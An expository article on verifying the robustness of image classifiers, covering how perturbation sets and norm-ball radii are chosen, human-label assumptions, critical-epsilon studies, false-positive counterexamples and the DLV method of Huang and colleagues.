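# Choosing the neighbourhood and the manipulation set when verifying image classifiers

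## What robustness verification proves and what the user has to choose

Robustness verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a neural network gives the same answer for every input in a specified set. An image classifier is a network that assigns each picture a label such as "stop sign" or "7", and the set usually consists of one picture and many slightly altered versions of it. A verifier is a program that searches for either a proof that the label stays the same across the whole set or an altered picture that gets a different label. The user has to choose the set, and the verifier can find errors only on pictures in that set.

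Interest in the problem goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and co-authors showed that highly accurate networks change their answers after alterations that a person barely notices. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing robustness claims, shows a typical case in which a network recognises a handwritten 0 but reports a 5 with high confidence once a faint pattern is added. Good accuracy on a test set does not rule this out, because the test set contains only the images that somebody collected.

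### The claim

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, measure 28 × 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Colour images have three numbers per pixel, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A classifier is a function f that takes such a list, computes a score for every label, and returns the label with the highest score.

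Write x for the original image and S(x) for the perturbation set, meaning the changed images that the verifier covers. The claim is then:

for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x).

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) splits claims of this kind into a precondition (x′ lies in S(x)) and a postcondition (the label is the same). A specification for MNIST digits in the Vehicle language closely follows this form. If a perturbation changes no pixel by more than ε and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, the network must still favour the original digit. The Vehicle tutorial sets ε to 0.005 and checks two images. Each image takes nine queries, as many as there are rival digits, and both pass.

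The claim covers only a single image x, and a result for a whole dataset is just a count of how many images passed. The claim also doesn't imply that f(x) is correct. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a network giving every image the same label satisfies the claim but is useless. They therefore state the property only for images that the network already classifies correctly.

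### Three verdicts

A verifier can prove the claim, find a counterexample (an image in S(x) that the classifier labels differently from the original), or stop without deciding. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0.

Ordinary testing can only find counterexamples. A tester picks images from S(x), at random or by a cleverer search, and runs the classifier on each. A different label on any of them disproves the claim, but if all the labels match, the claim is still unproven because an untested image may get a different label. Testing every image is infeasible even when the allowed changes are small. If each pixel of an MNIST digit may change by at most one grey level, S(x) has up to 3^784 members, or about 10^374.

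A verifier avoids the enumeration by reasoning about the whole set at once. One of the simplest methods in Albarghouthi's textbook replaces each pixel value with the interval of values that S(x) allows, then applies the network's arithmetic to those intervals. This gives an interval for each label that contains every score an image in the set could produce. Suppose there are two labels, with intervals of 0.1 to 0.2 for "cat" and 0.3 to 0.4 for "dog". This proves that "dog" wins for every image in the set. If the interval for "dog" were 0.15 to 0.4 instead, the two would overlap, and the method couldn't determine whether "dog" always wins. The set might contain a real counterexample, or the intervals might just be wider than necessary.

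Tighter methods take longer. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, Singh and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete, so known methods can become impossibly slow in the worst case. How often this happens depends on the network. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, not all of them about images. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to 1,182, which left 209 without a correct verdict within the time limit. On six image classifiers trained specifically for robustness, the same tool ran for more than 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 claims.

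Counterexamples are easy to check because anyone can run the classifier on the offending image, as the competition's organisers do. Proofs are harder to audit, and verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up an answer with a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest. Many verifiers also assume exact real numbers, whereas hardware rounds, so the network in the proof can differ from the one that runs on a computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) therefore calls the network in its problem statement a theoretical one. None of this affects the choice of S(x), but it means that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the classifier.

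### Four ways to measure a change

Most perturbation sets rely on a distance between images, and four such distances are in common use. For example, changing a three-pixel image from (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.6, 0.5) changes the pixel values by +0.3, 0 and −0.4.

| Distance | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | the number of pixels that changed | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the sizes of the changes | 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
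| L2 | the straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes | √(0.09 + 0 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| L∞ | the largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 |

The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all images within distance ε of x. The changed image above lies inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.4 and outside the L2 ball of the same radius. (L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count as it was, but people speak of L0 balls anyway.)

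The choice of distance affects which changes count as small. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of only 0.1, but an L2 distance of 2.8, an L1 distance of 78.4 and an L0 distance of 784. Turning a single black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under all four. The brightened digit is therefore much closer to the original than the digit with one changed pixel under L∞, but farther from it under the other three. Published work tends to use L∞, partly out of habit. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), for example, adopts it because earlier research on verification did.

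### Why the verifier cannot supply the set

In older kinds of program verification, the specification comes from mathematics. In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a small routine computed the factorial function, which has an exact definition. Recognising a cat has no such definition, and Albarghouthi observes that people use deep learning for such tasks because nobody can write down what they consist of. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raises the question of how to specify a car's vision module that has to tell humans from other objects.

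*CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for building specifications with simulators, explains why it is hard to specify correct behaviour for a vision system in terms of pixels. Every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense, and no one can describe which. Requiring a car to detect every pedestrian does not help, because checking that requirement on an image means already knowing where the pedestrians are. A program that could find them from the pixels without mistakes would have solved the original problem. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, avoids this difficulty by stating requirements for the whole system, such as the car, and judging the vision component by its effect on whether the system meets them.

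According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), robustness remains well defined where a full specification is impractical or impossible, and the field still centres on it. Instead of defining a stop sign, the user only has to choose one picture that everybody agrees shows a stop sign and specify a set of variations on it that everybody would still call a stop sign. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) explicitly assumes that around the image lies a region, specified by the user, in which a human observer would give every point the same class.

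So S(x) stands in for human judgement. The verifier takes the set as given and cannot detect members that look nothing like a stop sign. Albarghouthi and others in the field hold that specifying a property is harder than verifying it. This is easy to see with images, where a proof can be flawless even if the set is badly chosen.

### The neighbourhood and the manipulation set

Huang and colleagues divide the user's choice into two parts. The neighbourhood, or region, is the set of images around an input image x that should keep x's label. The manipulation set lists the permitted changes, such as a scratch, a shift in camera angle or different lighting. They leave both choices to the user's knowledge of the application. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar division from the attacker's perspective, requiring a counterexample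 to come from a set of allowed inputs, lie within a given distance of the original and make the network misbehave.

Suppose, for example, that the neighbourhood is the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around a photograph of a stop sign, and the only manipulation is to darken every pixel by the same amount, between 0 and 0.3. The perturbation set then contains the versions of the photograph that are uniformly darkened by at most 0.1. It excludes a speckled version with changes of 0.05, which is in the neighbourhood but cannot be produced by uniform darkening. It also excludes a version darkened by 0.2, because although the manipulation is permitted, the result is outside the neighbourhood.

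Often either the neighbourhood or the manipulation set determines nearly all of what is verified. With a plain norm ball, the manipulations include every possible change to the pixels, and only the radius limits them. Singh and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, in which a photograph of a car is rotated by up to d degrees either way and the range of angles replaces the distance. Huang and colleagues work out when checking a finite list of manipulations is enough to decide whether a classifier is robust across a whole region.

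### Missed errors and false alarms

The user wants to cover the intended set, which consists of the images that can arise in use and that a person would still give the original label. Nobody has a list of these images. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) observes that almost all work on robustness begins by specifying some perturbation set, although people care about sets of "natural" or imperceptible changes. The perturbation set can therefore leave out images that belong to the intended set, or include images that don't.

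The perturbation set can be too narrow. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's classifier keeps the label "stop sign" for every image in the L∞ ball of radius 0.1. On the road, the camera is slightly tilted, so some pixels along the edges of the white letters switch between red and white. They change by far more than 0.1, so the tilted image is outside the ball. If the classifier labels it "speed limit", the proof is still correct, but the image is a missed error, meaning a misclassified image that is in the intended set but outside the perturbation set.

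The perturbation set can also be too wide. Suppose it contains all rotations of a handwritten 6. A rotation of 180 degrees turns the 6 into a 9, the classifier labels it 9, and the verifier returns a counterexample. This is a false alarm, a counterexample that lies in the perturbation set but outside the intended set. Norm balls produce false alarms too. Albarghouthi considers a 7 with one small white dot in the black background, which a classifier should ignore. The image with the dot is at L∞ distance 1 from the original, so an L∞ ball that includes it must have radius at least 1, and that ball also contains the all-black and all-white images. An L2 ball of radius 1 also includes the image with the dot, but it allows large changes to only a few pixels.

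A false alarm is easier to detect than a missed error, because the verifier returns an image and a person can see that it is no longer a 6. That image still makes the claim about the whole set false, so the user has to redraw the set before proving anything about the sensible part. When an error lies outside the perturbation set, the user sees only the verdict "proved", and someone has to test images from outside the set to find the error.

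Widening the set to catch more errors tends to produce more false alarms. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) tries to measure both effects. Its first test is whether the perturbation set contains something within a small distance δ of a given real altered image. A norm ball big enough to contain everything passes this test trivially, so for sets that come with probabilities, the paper also requires that alterations that really occur be likely under the set.

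### From one set to another

A proof of robustness for S(x) also holds for every subset of S(x), while a counterexample found in S(x) also refutes robustness for any larger set that contains it.

No image's L∞ distance from x exceeds its L2 distance, so the L2 ball of radius 0.1 around x lies inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, and a proof for the L∞ ball covers both. Interval methods rely on this because they cannot represent an L2 ball exactly. They try to prove the claim for the smallest box that contains the ball. A proof for the box also covers the ball, but a failed attempt leaves the ball undecided, because the failure may come from a corner of the box outside the ball.

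The proof guarantees nothing about images outside S(x), however close they are. If ε is 0.1, an image at distance 0.11 may get any label. Another photograph of the same stop sign needs its own proof unless it falls inside the set. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers would like to know about all the "relevant" balls, but that these have no formal characterisation and in practice people use the balls around a set of test images as an estimate.

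Proofs that cover two manipulations separately also may not cover them in combination. If one proof covers every tilt of the stop sign up to ten degrees and another covers every darkening up to 0.1, a sign that is both tilted and darkened may fall outside both proofs.

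## How large the neighbourhood should be and what it may contain

A radius can be too small, because a proof covers only the images in the perturbation set. It can also be too large, because the proof shows that the classifier gives every image in the set the same label, which is desirable only if one label is correct for all of them.

### The same-label assumption

In the 2017 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues formally assume that the region around x contains only points that a human observer believes to be so close to x that "they should be classified the same as x". Elsewhere they make the stronger claims that the region "incontrovertibly supports the decision" and that its members are "indistinguishable by a human".

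These wordings are not equivalent. Anyone can tell a stop sign with a scratch across it from the clean original, yet it is still a stop sign. If people had to find every member indistinguishable from x, the region would exclude scratches and changes of camera angle, which are among the manipulations that Huang and colleagues want to cover. The workable version is about labels only. Write h(x′) for the label that a careful person would give to x′. The assumption is then:

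for every x′ in the neighbourhood, h(x′) = h(x).

This has the same form as the verifier's claim, with a person in place of the classifier. The difference is that nobody proves it.

Some images have no single correct label, even before they are altered. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, show an MNIST digit officially labelled 0 that also looks like a 6. A classifier that switches from 0 to 6 near such a digit has hardly made a mistake. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found MNIST images that look alike to people, and that the network also treats as similar, but that have different official labels.

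In practice, whoever sets the radius also judges the images in the neighbourhood, but there are far too many for that person to look at them all.

Experiments on human vision suggest that it is unsafe to accept a radius just because a few randomly altered images look fine. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) describes experiments in which people were asked what they saw in photographs altered by small L2 distances. Alterations designed with an ordinary network barely changed people's answers, but those designed with networks trained to withstand small changes strongly disrupted them, even when the alterations were still small by the standards of natural images. So a ball may look harmless in nearly every direction and still contain images that people would label differently.

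### Regions inside the network

A network computes its scores in layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers, called its activations. Huang and colleagues search for counterexamples layer by layer, so they need regions around the activations of x as well as around x itself. Their assumption applies to all these regions.

A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, points out that a person can hardly judge whether a list of activations is "close" to what it should be. The way the software picks its regions makes this difficulty worse, because it uses no human judgement about digits. For MNIST, it selects up to 150 of the 21,632 activations in the first hidden layer, choosing those furthest from the layer's average, and lets each change by up to 1.

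A region in a hidden layer often needs no justification of its own. Huang and colleagues require the region in each layer to cover the region in the layer before it, so every image in the input region produces activations inside the hidden region. If the classifier's label is constant across the hidden region, it is also constant across the input region, and a person only has to judge whether the images in the input region should share a label. The hidden region is then only an aid to calculation, much like the box that interval methods put around an L2 ball.

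A counterexample found in a hidden layer proves less than one found among input images, because some lists of activations correspond to no image and others correspond only to images outside the input region. The method discards the first kind and also has to check for the second. Together, these checks remove most of the problem.

Huang and colleagues allow the user to start the analysis in a hidden layer without specifying an input region. The remaining check is whether some image produces the hidden-layer activations and gets a different label, and that image may be far from the original. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the search started in the first hidden layer, and they describe the resulting changes as human-recognisable. Somebody then has to look at each counterexample to decide whether it is an error.

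Another criticism in the blog post is that some alterations are plainly visible, as in a street sign that the network relabels as a bird house. This counts against the wording "indistinguishable" but not against the same-label version, because a visibly damaged street sign should still be labelled a street sign.

### When the radius is too small

With 256 grey levels per pixel, the smallest change on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1/255, or about 0.004. An L∞ ball of radius 0.003 around an image therefore contains no other storable image, so for storable images, a proof over that ball establishes only the classifier's answer on the original. The Vehicle tutorial uses a radius of 0.005, which allows each pixel to change by one grey level.

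Somewhat larger balls still exclude nearly every image a user might photograph or write. Geng and colleagues measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit. For every digit, even the closest pair was much further apart than 0.05 in L∞, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Proofs at that radius around every training image would therefore cover 0% of the test images. Geng and colleagues call such specifications overfitted because they cover only the surroundings of known examples.

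A larger radius doesn't fix this. In one of their examples, a handwritten 1 from the test set lies much further than 0.2 from the nearest training image, and the network already misclassifies an altered version of that training image at distance 0.2. More generally, the radius has to stay below 0.5. A plain grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within L∞ distance 0.5 of every possible image, so a classifier that was constant on the balls of radius 0.5 around a 3 and around a 5 would have to call the grey image both 3 and 5. But two handwritten 1s are at distance 1 if even a single pixel is white in one and black in the other, so a ball of radius below 0.5 around one would not contain the other.

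The problem here is more the choice of distance measure than the size of the radius. L∞ balls suit faint changes spread over the picture, and a proof for a small radius is useful against an attacker who can only make such changes, but it is weak evidence about how the classifier will handle new handwriting. Geng and colleagues therefore define regions by which of the network's units are active, rather than by distance.

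### When the neighbourhood contains a change of label

Suppose the neighbourhood contains an image x* that people would label differently from x. Suppose also that the classifier labels x correctly and that a verifier proves its label constant on the whole neighbourhood. Then

f(x*) = f(x) = h(x) ≠ h(x*).

The proof of robustness guarantees that the classifier misclassifies x*, whereas a classifier that failed verification might have classified it correctly.

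Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens with published MNIST classifiers. They call images like x* invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier's answer stays the same when it should change. To make them, they took a digit, searched the dataset for images of other digits, and shifted and rotated those images slightly to line up with it. They then altered the digit, using the closest match as a guide and staying within a fixed distance of the original. They generated 100 altered digits for each type of distance. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the distance limit.

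Forty evaluators then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new one. The evaluators were reliable, agreeing unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits and by more than 90% on each of the other two. At L∞ radius 0.3, the label changed for 21% of the digits altered automatically and 26% of those altered by hand. At radius 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

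Radius 0.4 matters because an earlier team had published a classifier proven robust at that radius on 87% of the MNIST test images. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their altered digits. On the 100 digits altered automatically, it kept the original label 96% of the time, as a robust classifier should, but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. They found no mistake in the proof, but the 87% doesn't measure accuracy on images within that radius, because many of them no longer show the original digit.

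Classifiers built for robustness did worse on this test than an ordinary network. Among the altered digits at radius 0.4 whose label had changed, the ordinary network's labels matched people's on 51%. The figure was 8% for Binary-ABS, a classifier that withstands known attacks at that radius on 60% of test images. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks to withstand increasingly large changes, and their labels matched people's less often as the training radius grew. The match rate was already lower than the ordinary network's at training radii under 0.1, so choosing a small radius reduces the problem but does not remove it.

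Test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the dataset contains few of the in-between shapes that these classifiers get wrong. A network can also rely on cues that happen to work in the dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one under changes of 0.4 per pixel, though people wouldn't read digits that way.

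### Where labels start to change in photographs

MNIST digits keep their labels under unusually large changes because they are white strokes on black. Photographs have less contrast, and their labels can change at much smaller radii. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an L∞ change of 16/255, or about 0.06, makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain. Both are classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A random change of the same size is meaningless to a viewer. Tramèr and colleagues also cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10.

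The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, and the assumption fails there too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that correctly labelled 73.71% of the test images after a standard set of attacks at this radius. The other 2,629 attacked images fooled it, and three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled them all. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence.

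By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the classifier, and the rest showed nothing clear. The raters were few and belonged to the team. Some CIFAR-10 photographs are also hard to recognise even before an attack, but the team checked for this and found that human accuracy averaged 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions.

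The 727 images are about 7% of the 10,000 in the test set. For at least those photographs, a proof of robustness at 8/255 would have shown that the classifier gives the wrong label to an altered image, or that it keeps its label on an unrecognisable one. Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that benchmarks should leave such images out and that future attacks should have to preserve the label.

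### Why no single radius is right

Suppose the radius is chosen separately for each image x, and let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image that people would give a different label. Any ball around x with a radius below r(x) contains no such image, although it may still contain images that people can't label at all. Experiments only give upper limits on r(x), so they can't show that a radius is small enough. If somebody turns a 3 into a 5 at distance 0.3, then r(x) is at most 0.3, but another alteration might change the label at a smaller distance.

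Even the exact value of r(x) would leave errors uncovered. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch and two altered versions, each at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. In one, a pineapple replaces the bird, and the other has imperceptible random noise. A radius of 19 or more includes the pineapple, so a classifier proved constant there labels the pineapple a goldfinch. A smaller radius excludes the noisy goldfinch, and the classifier may mislabel it without the verifier detecting the error. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, because replacing a small object changes few pixels.

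A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose some distance placed every image closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. One could then classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving the new image the label of the nearest example.

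### The critical ε of an image

One can look for the largest radius at which the classifier provably keeps an image's label, instead of fixing a radius in advance. This radius is called the critical ε of the image.

A binary search can locate this radius, because a proof at one radius also holds at smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius also holds at larger ones. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 200 candidate radii from 0.001 to 0.399. If the verifier proves the claim at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the search records 0.003, a lower bound on the exact value. The study covered 12 MNIST classifiers that are common in verification research, with up to 100 training images and 100 test images per classifier. The search ran two checks at a time and needed about 12 per image on average,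 with up to an hour for each check. In 61 of 2,301 cases, time-outs or other failures left a wider gap than usual between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample.

The results show that the more robust of two networks at one radius can be the less robust at another, which a test at a single radius would miss. At ε = 0.012, a common setting, one network was provably robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first fell to 49% and the second to 66%.

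For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference between training and test images, and suggest that a sample of images may be enough to estimate a network's robustness on new ones. But with about 100 images per distribution, the tests could easily miss modest departures. Most of the networks they trained specifically for robustness didn't fit the log-normal pattern.

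A critical ε is also specific to one image and one trained network. Between pairs of networks, the rank correlation of critical values averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, so an image that is hard to disturb for one network may be easy to disturb for another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports extreme differences in certified robustness between networks that differ only in their random training seed. It also reports that robustness carries over to test images to varying degrees, which is a reason for caution about the agreement that Bosman and colleagues found.

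None of this establishes how large the critical ε should be, because the critical ε describes only the classifier, while r(x) describes how people see the picture. If the critical ε is below r(x), the classifier changes its answer on some image that people would either label as before or find unrecognisable. If it reaches r(x), the classifier is provably wrong about some image. For the ordinary networks in the comparison above, the radii of 0.012 and 0.04 are far below the 0.3 at which Tramèr and colleagues found changed digits, so a higher critical ε is probably an improvement, but it may be a defect for a classifier certified at 0.4.

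### Whether a person would accept the counterexample

A person looking at a counterexample may find the classifier's new label reasonable. Afzal and colleagues measured how often this happens. They allow an image to have several acceptable labels and call a counterexample a false positive if the classifier's answer is one of them. For example, if an altered 0 now looks equally like a 6 and the classifier answers 6, the counterexample is a false positive.

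The experiments ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,000 random images from each dataset. There were thousands of counterexamples, too many to inspect by hand, so the experiments used a panel of other classifiers in place of a human judge. A label was acceptable if roughly 30% of the panel chose it. The headline false-positive rates are 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each matches the counts for a single network at ε = 0.03. Across all the networks and radii tested, the counts give about 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

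Afzal and colleagues then checked those two networks by hand and found that the panel had missed more false positives than it had wrongly reported. For the MNIST network, the corrected count of false positives is 79 of 695 counterexamples, or 11.4% (the paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts). For the CIFAR-10 network, it is 35 of 615, or 5.7%.

They also changed what the verifier searches for. If the panel thinks the original image could be a 1 or a 7, the verifier has to find an altered version that the network labels as neither. The results for the MNIST network, again checked by hand, were as follows.

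| Outcome at ε = 0.03 | Ordinary search | Search that allows the panel's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 294 | 307 |
| Genuine counterexample | 616 | 660 |
| False positive | 79 | 22 |
| Timed out | 4 | 4 |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual robustness claim is too strict and can stop a verifier from approving a trustworthy network. Their figures give only modest support for this, since proofs rose by 13 and genuine counterexamples by 44. So in most of the doubtful cases, the network also made a real mistake nearby, and the verifier had returned a poor example of it.

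That may not hold for more robust classifiers. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 11% of the images that fooled the classifier also led most of the human raters to the same wrong label. This is roughly twice the rate of false positives in the hand-checked CIFAR-10 network at almost the same radius. The comparison is loose because their images came from attacks instead of a verifier and the rating rules differ. But the higher rate fits the experiments on human vision, in which the changes that misled people came from networks trained for robustness. As a classifier stops making mistakes that people wouldn't make, a larger share of its remaining counterexamples are images that people also get wrong.

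## When a finite set of manipulations covers the neighbourhood

A neighbourhood usually contains far more images than a program can test, and infinitely many if pixel values can be any real numbers. Huang and colleagues therefore replace it with a finite number of test points and work out when those points are enough. The steps from one test point to the next must leave no part of the neighbourhood uncovered, and they must be so small that the label cannot change and change back within a single step. The first condition is a matter of geometry, but the second is much harder to establish because it depends on the classifier.

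### Steps, boxes and ladders

In the formal theory, a manipulation such as a scratch or a change of lighting is a function that turns one point into another, where a point is either an image or a list of activations in a hidden layer. The two points span a box, which contains every point whose coordinates all lie between theirs. For example, if a manipulation adds 0.2 to the first pixel of the two-pixel image (0.2, 0.5) and subtracts 0.1 from the second, the box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first pixel and from 0.4 to 0.5 in the second. It therefore also contains (0.4, 0.5), where only the first pixel has changed. Boxes suit changes to individual pixels better than movements of the whole picture, because a photograph rotated by five degrees need not lie in the box between the original and the photograph rotated by ten.

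A set of manipulations is valid at a point if the boxes they span together surround the point, so that it lies in the interior of their union. Each box has the point at one corner and fills only one combination of directions. In two dimensions, four diagonal steps are enough, one for each quarter around the point, and removing any of them would leave the point on the edge of the union. The number needed doubles with each extra dimension, so n dimensions require at least 2^n steps, or about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

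Repeated steps form a ladder, which starts at the original point x. Each later point comes from applying a valid manipulation to the one before, and the ladder ends when the next step would leave the region. Huang and colleagues call a set of ladders complete if, from every point a ladder reaches, each available step is continued by some ladder in the set. A complete set is thus a tree rooted at x that branches at every point. The set is covering if the boxes along all its ladders together contain the whole region.

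The verifier then counts the steps at which the classifier's label changes. If the label does not change on any ladder in a complete and covering set, the network is safe with respect to the region and the manipulations.

Most attacks explore much less than this. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for example, shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that, by a linear estimate, most increases the network's error. Repeating the shift produces a single unbranched ladder whose boxes don't cover the region. Such an attack can therefore fail even when the region contains a misclassified image.

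### What the two theorems establish

Two theorems connect safety under a set of manipulations with the claim users care about, that every point in the region has the same label as x.

Theorem 1: if every point in the region has x's label, the network is safe under any set of manipulations.

By Theorem 2, if the network is safe under a set of minimal manipulations, it gives every point in the region the same label as x.

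The first theorem is nearly obvious. Every point on a ladder lies in the region, so if the whole region has one label, no ladder can contain a change of label.

The second depends on what "minimal" means. A step is minimal if its box contains no point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. The two ends may have different labels, because testing them would reveal the change. The definition has to consider every point in the box, not just those that the chosen manipulations can reach. Otherwise the steps in a very coarse set would count as minimal merely because the set included nothing finer.

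To prove this, suppose some point y in the region has a different label from x. Because the ladders are covering, y lies in the box of some step, and because they are complete, the verifier tests both ends of that step. If both ends had x's label, the label of y would differ from both, which would contradict minimality. So at least one end has a different label from x, and the verifier finds it.

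When the steps are minimal, the perturbation set is the entire neighbourhood, even though the verifier checks only finitely many points. Otherwise, the result holds only for the points it checked. The blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* tentatively interprets the ladders as a finite set of manipulations that span the space of possible ones. This describes covering fairly well, but steps can cover a region completely and still miss an error inside it.

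### An error between the test points

Huang and colleagues show this with a network small enough to draw. It takes the coordinates of a point in the plane and classifies the point as above or below a curve. It has three hidden layers of 20 units each, and after training on 5,000 points it is more than 99% accurate.

The region extends 1.0 in each direction from the original point (3.59, 1.11), so it is the square [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11]. The manipulation set has eight steps, which lead to the square's four corners and the midpoints of its four sides. Together with the original point, this gives nine test points.

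All nine points get the same label, so the network is safe with respect to the region and these eight manipulations, even though the region contains points with the other label. The boxes of the four diagonal steps are unit squares that exactly fill the region, so the steps leave no gap. But at least one of these boxes contains a point with the other label even though both of its tested ends have the original one, so that step isn't minimal.

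The software then analyses the first hidden layer. It selects two of the 20 units, numbers 17 and 19, and lets their activations vary by up to 3.6 and 3.52 in either direction. It also chooses new steps in this layer that refine the old ones, meaning that a chain of new steps must be able to reproduce the effect of each old step. The software also tests the intermediate points of these chains. One of them has the other label when mapped back to the plane, so the network is no longer safe.

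Shorter steps in the plane could have found the same change. With steps of 0.5, the verifier would have tested 25 points instead of nine. Huang and colleagues work in the hidden layers because they expect the classes to be easier to separate there, citing the view that deep networks gradually transform images until a simple linear rule can tell the classes apart. The example does not test that view, but it does show that a verifier can correctly report that no manipulation in the set changes the class, even when another point in the region does.

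### How DLV chooses what to change

The software, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), works through the layers one at a time. In each layer, it chooses a region and a set of manipulations and looks for a change of label. If it finds none, it continues to the next layer. It does much of this using Z3, an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once.

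Users can specify the regions and manipulations themselves, but in the experiments DLV chose them automatically, using the activations furthest from the layer's average. Huang and colleagues reason that extreme activations hold the most explicit information about the picture, so changing them should affect the label most. They call this selection critical for reasonable performance on the leading networks of the time, and report that a dozen activations are often enough to find an error quickly in a network with thousands.

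This is a good argument for a method of finding errors but a weaker one for a method of proving their absence, because the search never changes the activations that DLV leaves out. In the MNIST network, the limit of 150 activations leaves out more than 99% of the first hidden layer.

Surrounding even 150 activations with boxes is impractical because it would take at least 2^150 steps, or about 10^45. DLV therefore splits the activations into groups, which Huang and colleagues call features, and assumes that the groups are independent. Their settings for image networks put five activations in each group, which gives 30 groups with 2^5 = 32 combinations of directions each, or 960 in total. However, checking the groups separately can miss a label change that occurs only when two groups change in a particular combination.

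The steps are also large. In that layer, a single step is 1, the most that an activation may rise or fall. DLV therefore tries only the original value and the two extremes, much as with the eight steps in the plane.

### What DLV found

One experiment used 500 randomly selected MNIST images and varied the number of activations that DLV could change in the first hidden layer. Any change of label counted as an error, on the assumption that a person would still see the original digit.

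| Activations DLV could change | Images with an error found | Average L2 distance of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 52.3% | 0.19 |
| 150 | 79% | 0.22 |
| 450 | 98% | 0.27 |

At least 45.7% of the images therefore passed with 75 activations but failed with 450. Only the manipulation set had changed. Someone who stopped at 75 could have concluded that the classifier was robust on nearly half of the images, but almost none of them withstood the search with 450 activations, which is still only about 2% of the layer.

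In this experiment, DLV searched the features in a fixed order along a single path instead of exploring the whole tree. It found no error for 2% of the images, but a failed search along one path proves nothing about them. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which picks pixels by their estimated effect on the network's output, did better at finding errors, succeeding on 99% of the images with an average L2 distance of 0.11. DLV can also follow many paths, and when it did so on one digit, it found a closer counterexample than JSMA did, at a distance of 0.14 instead of 0.17.

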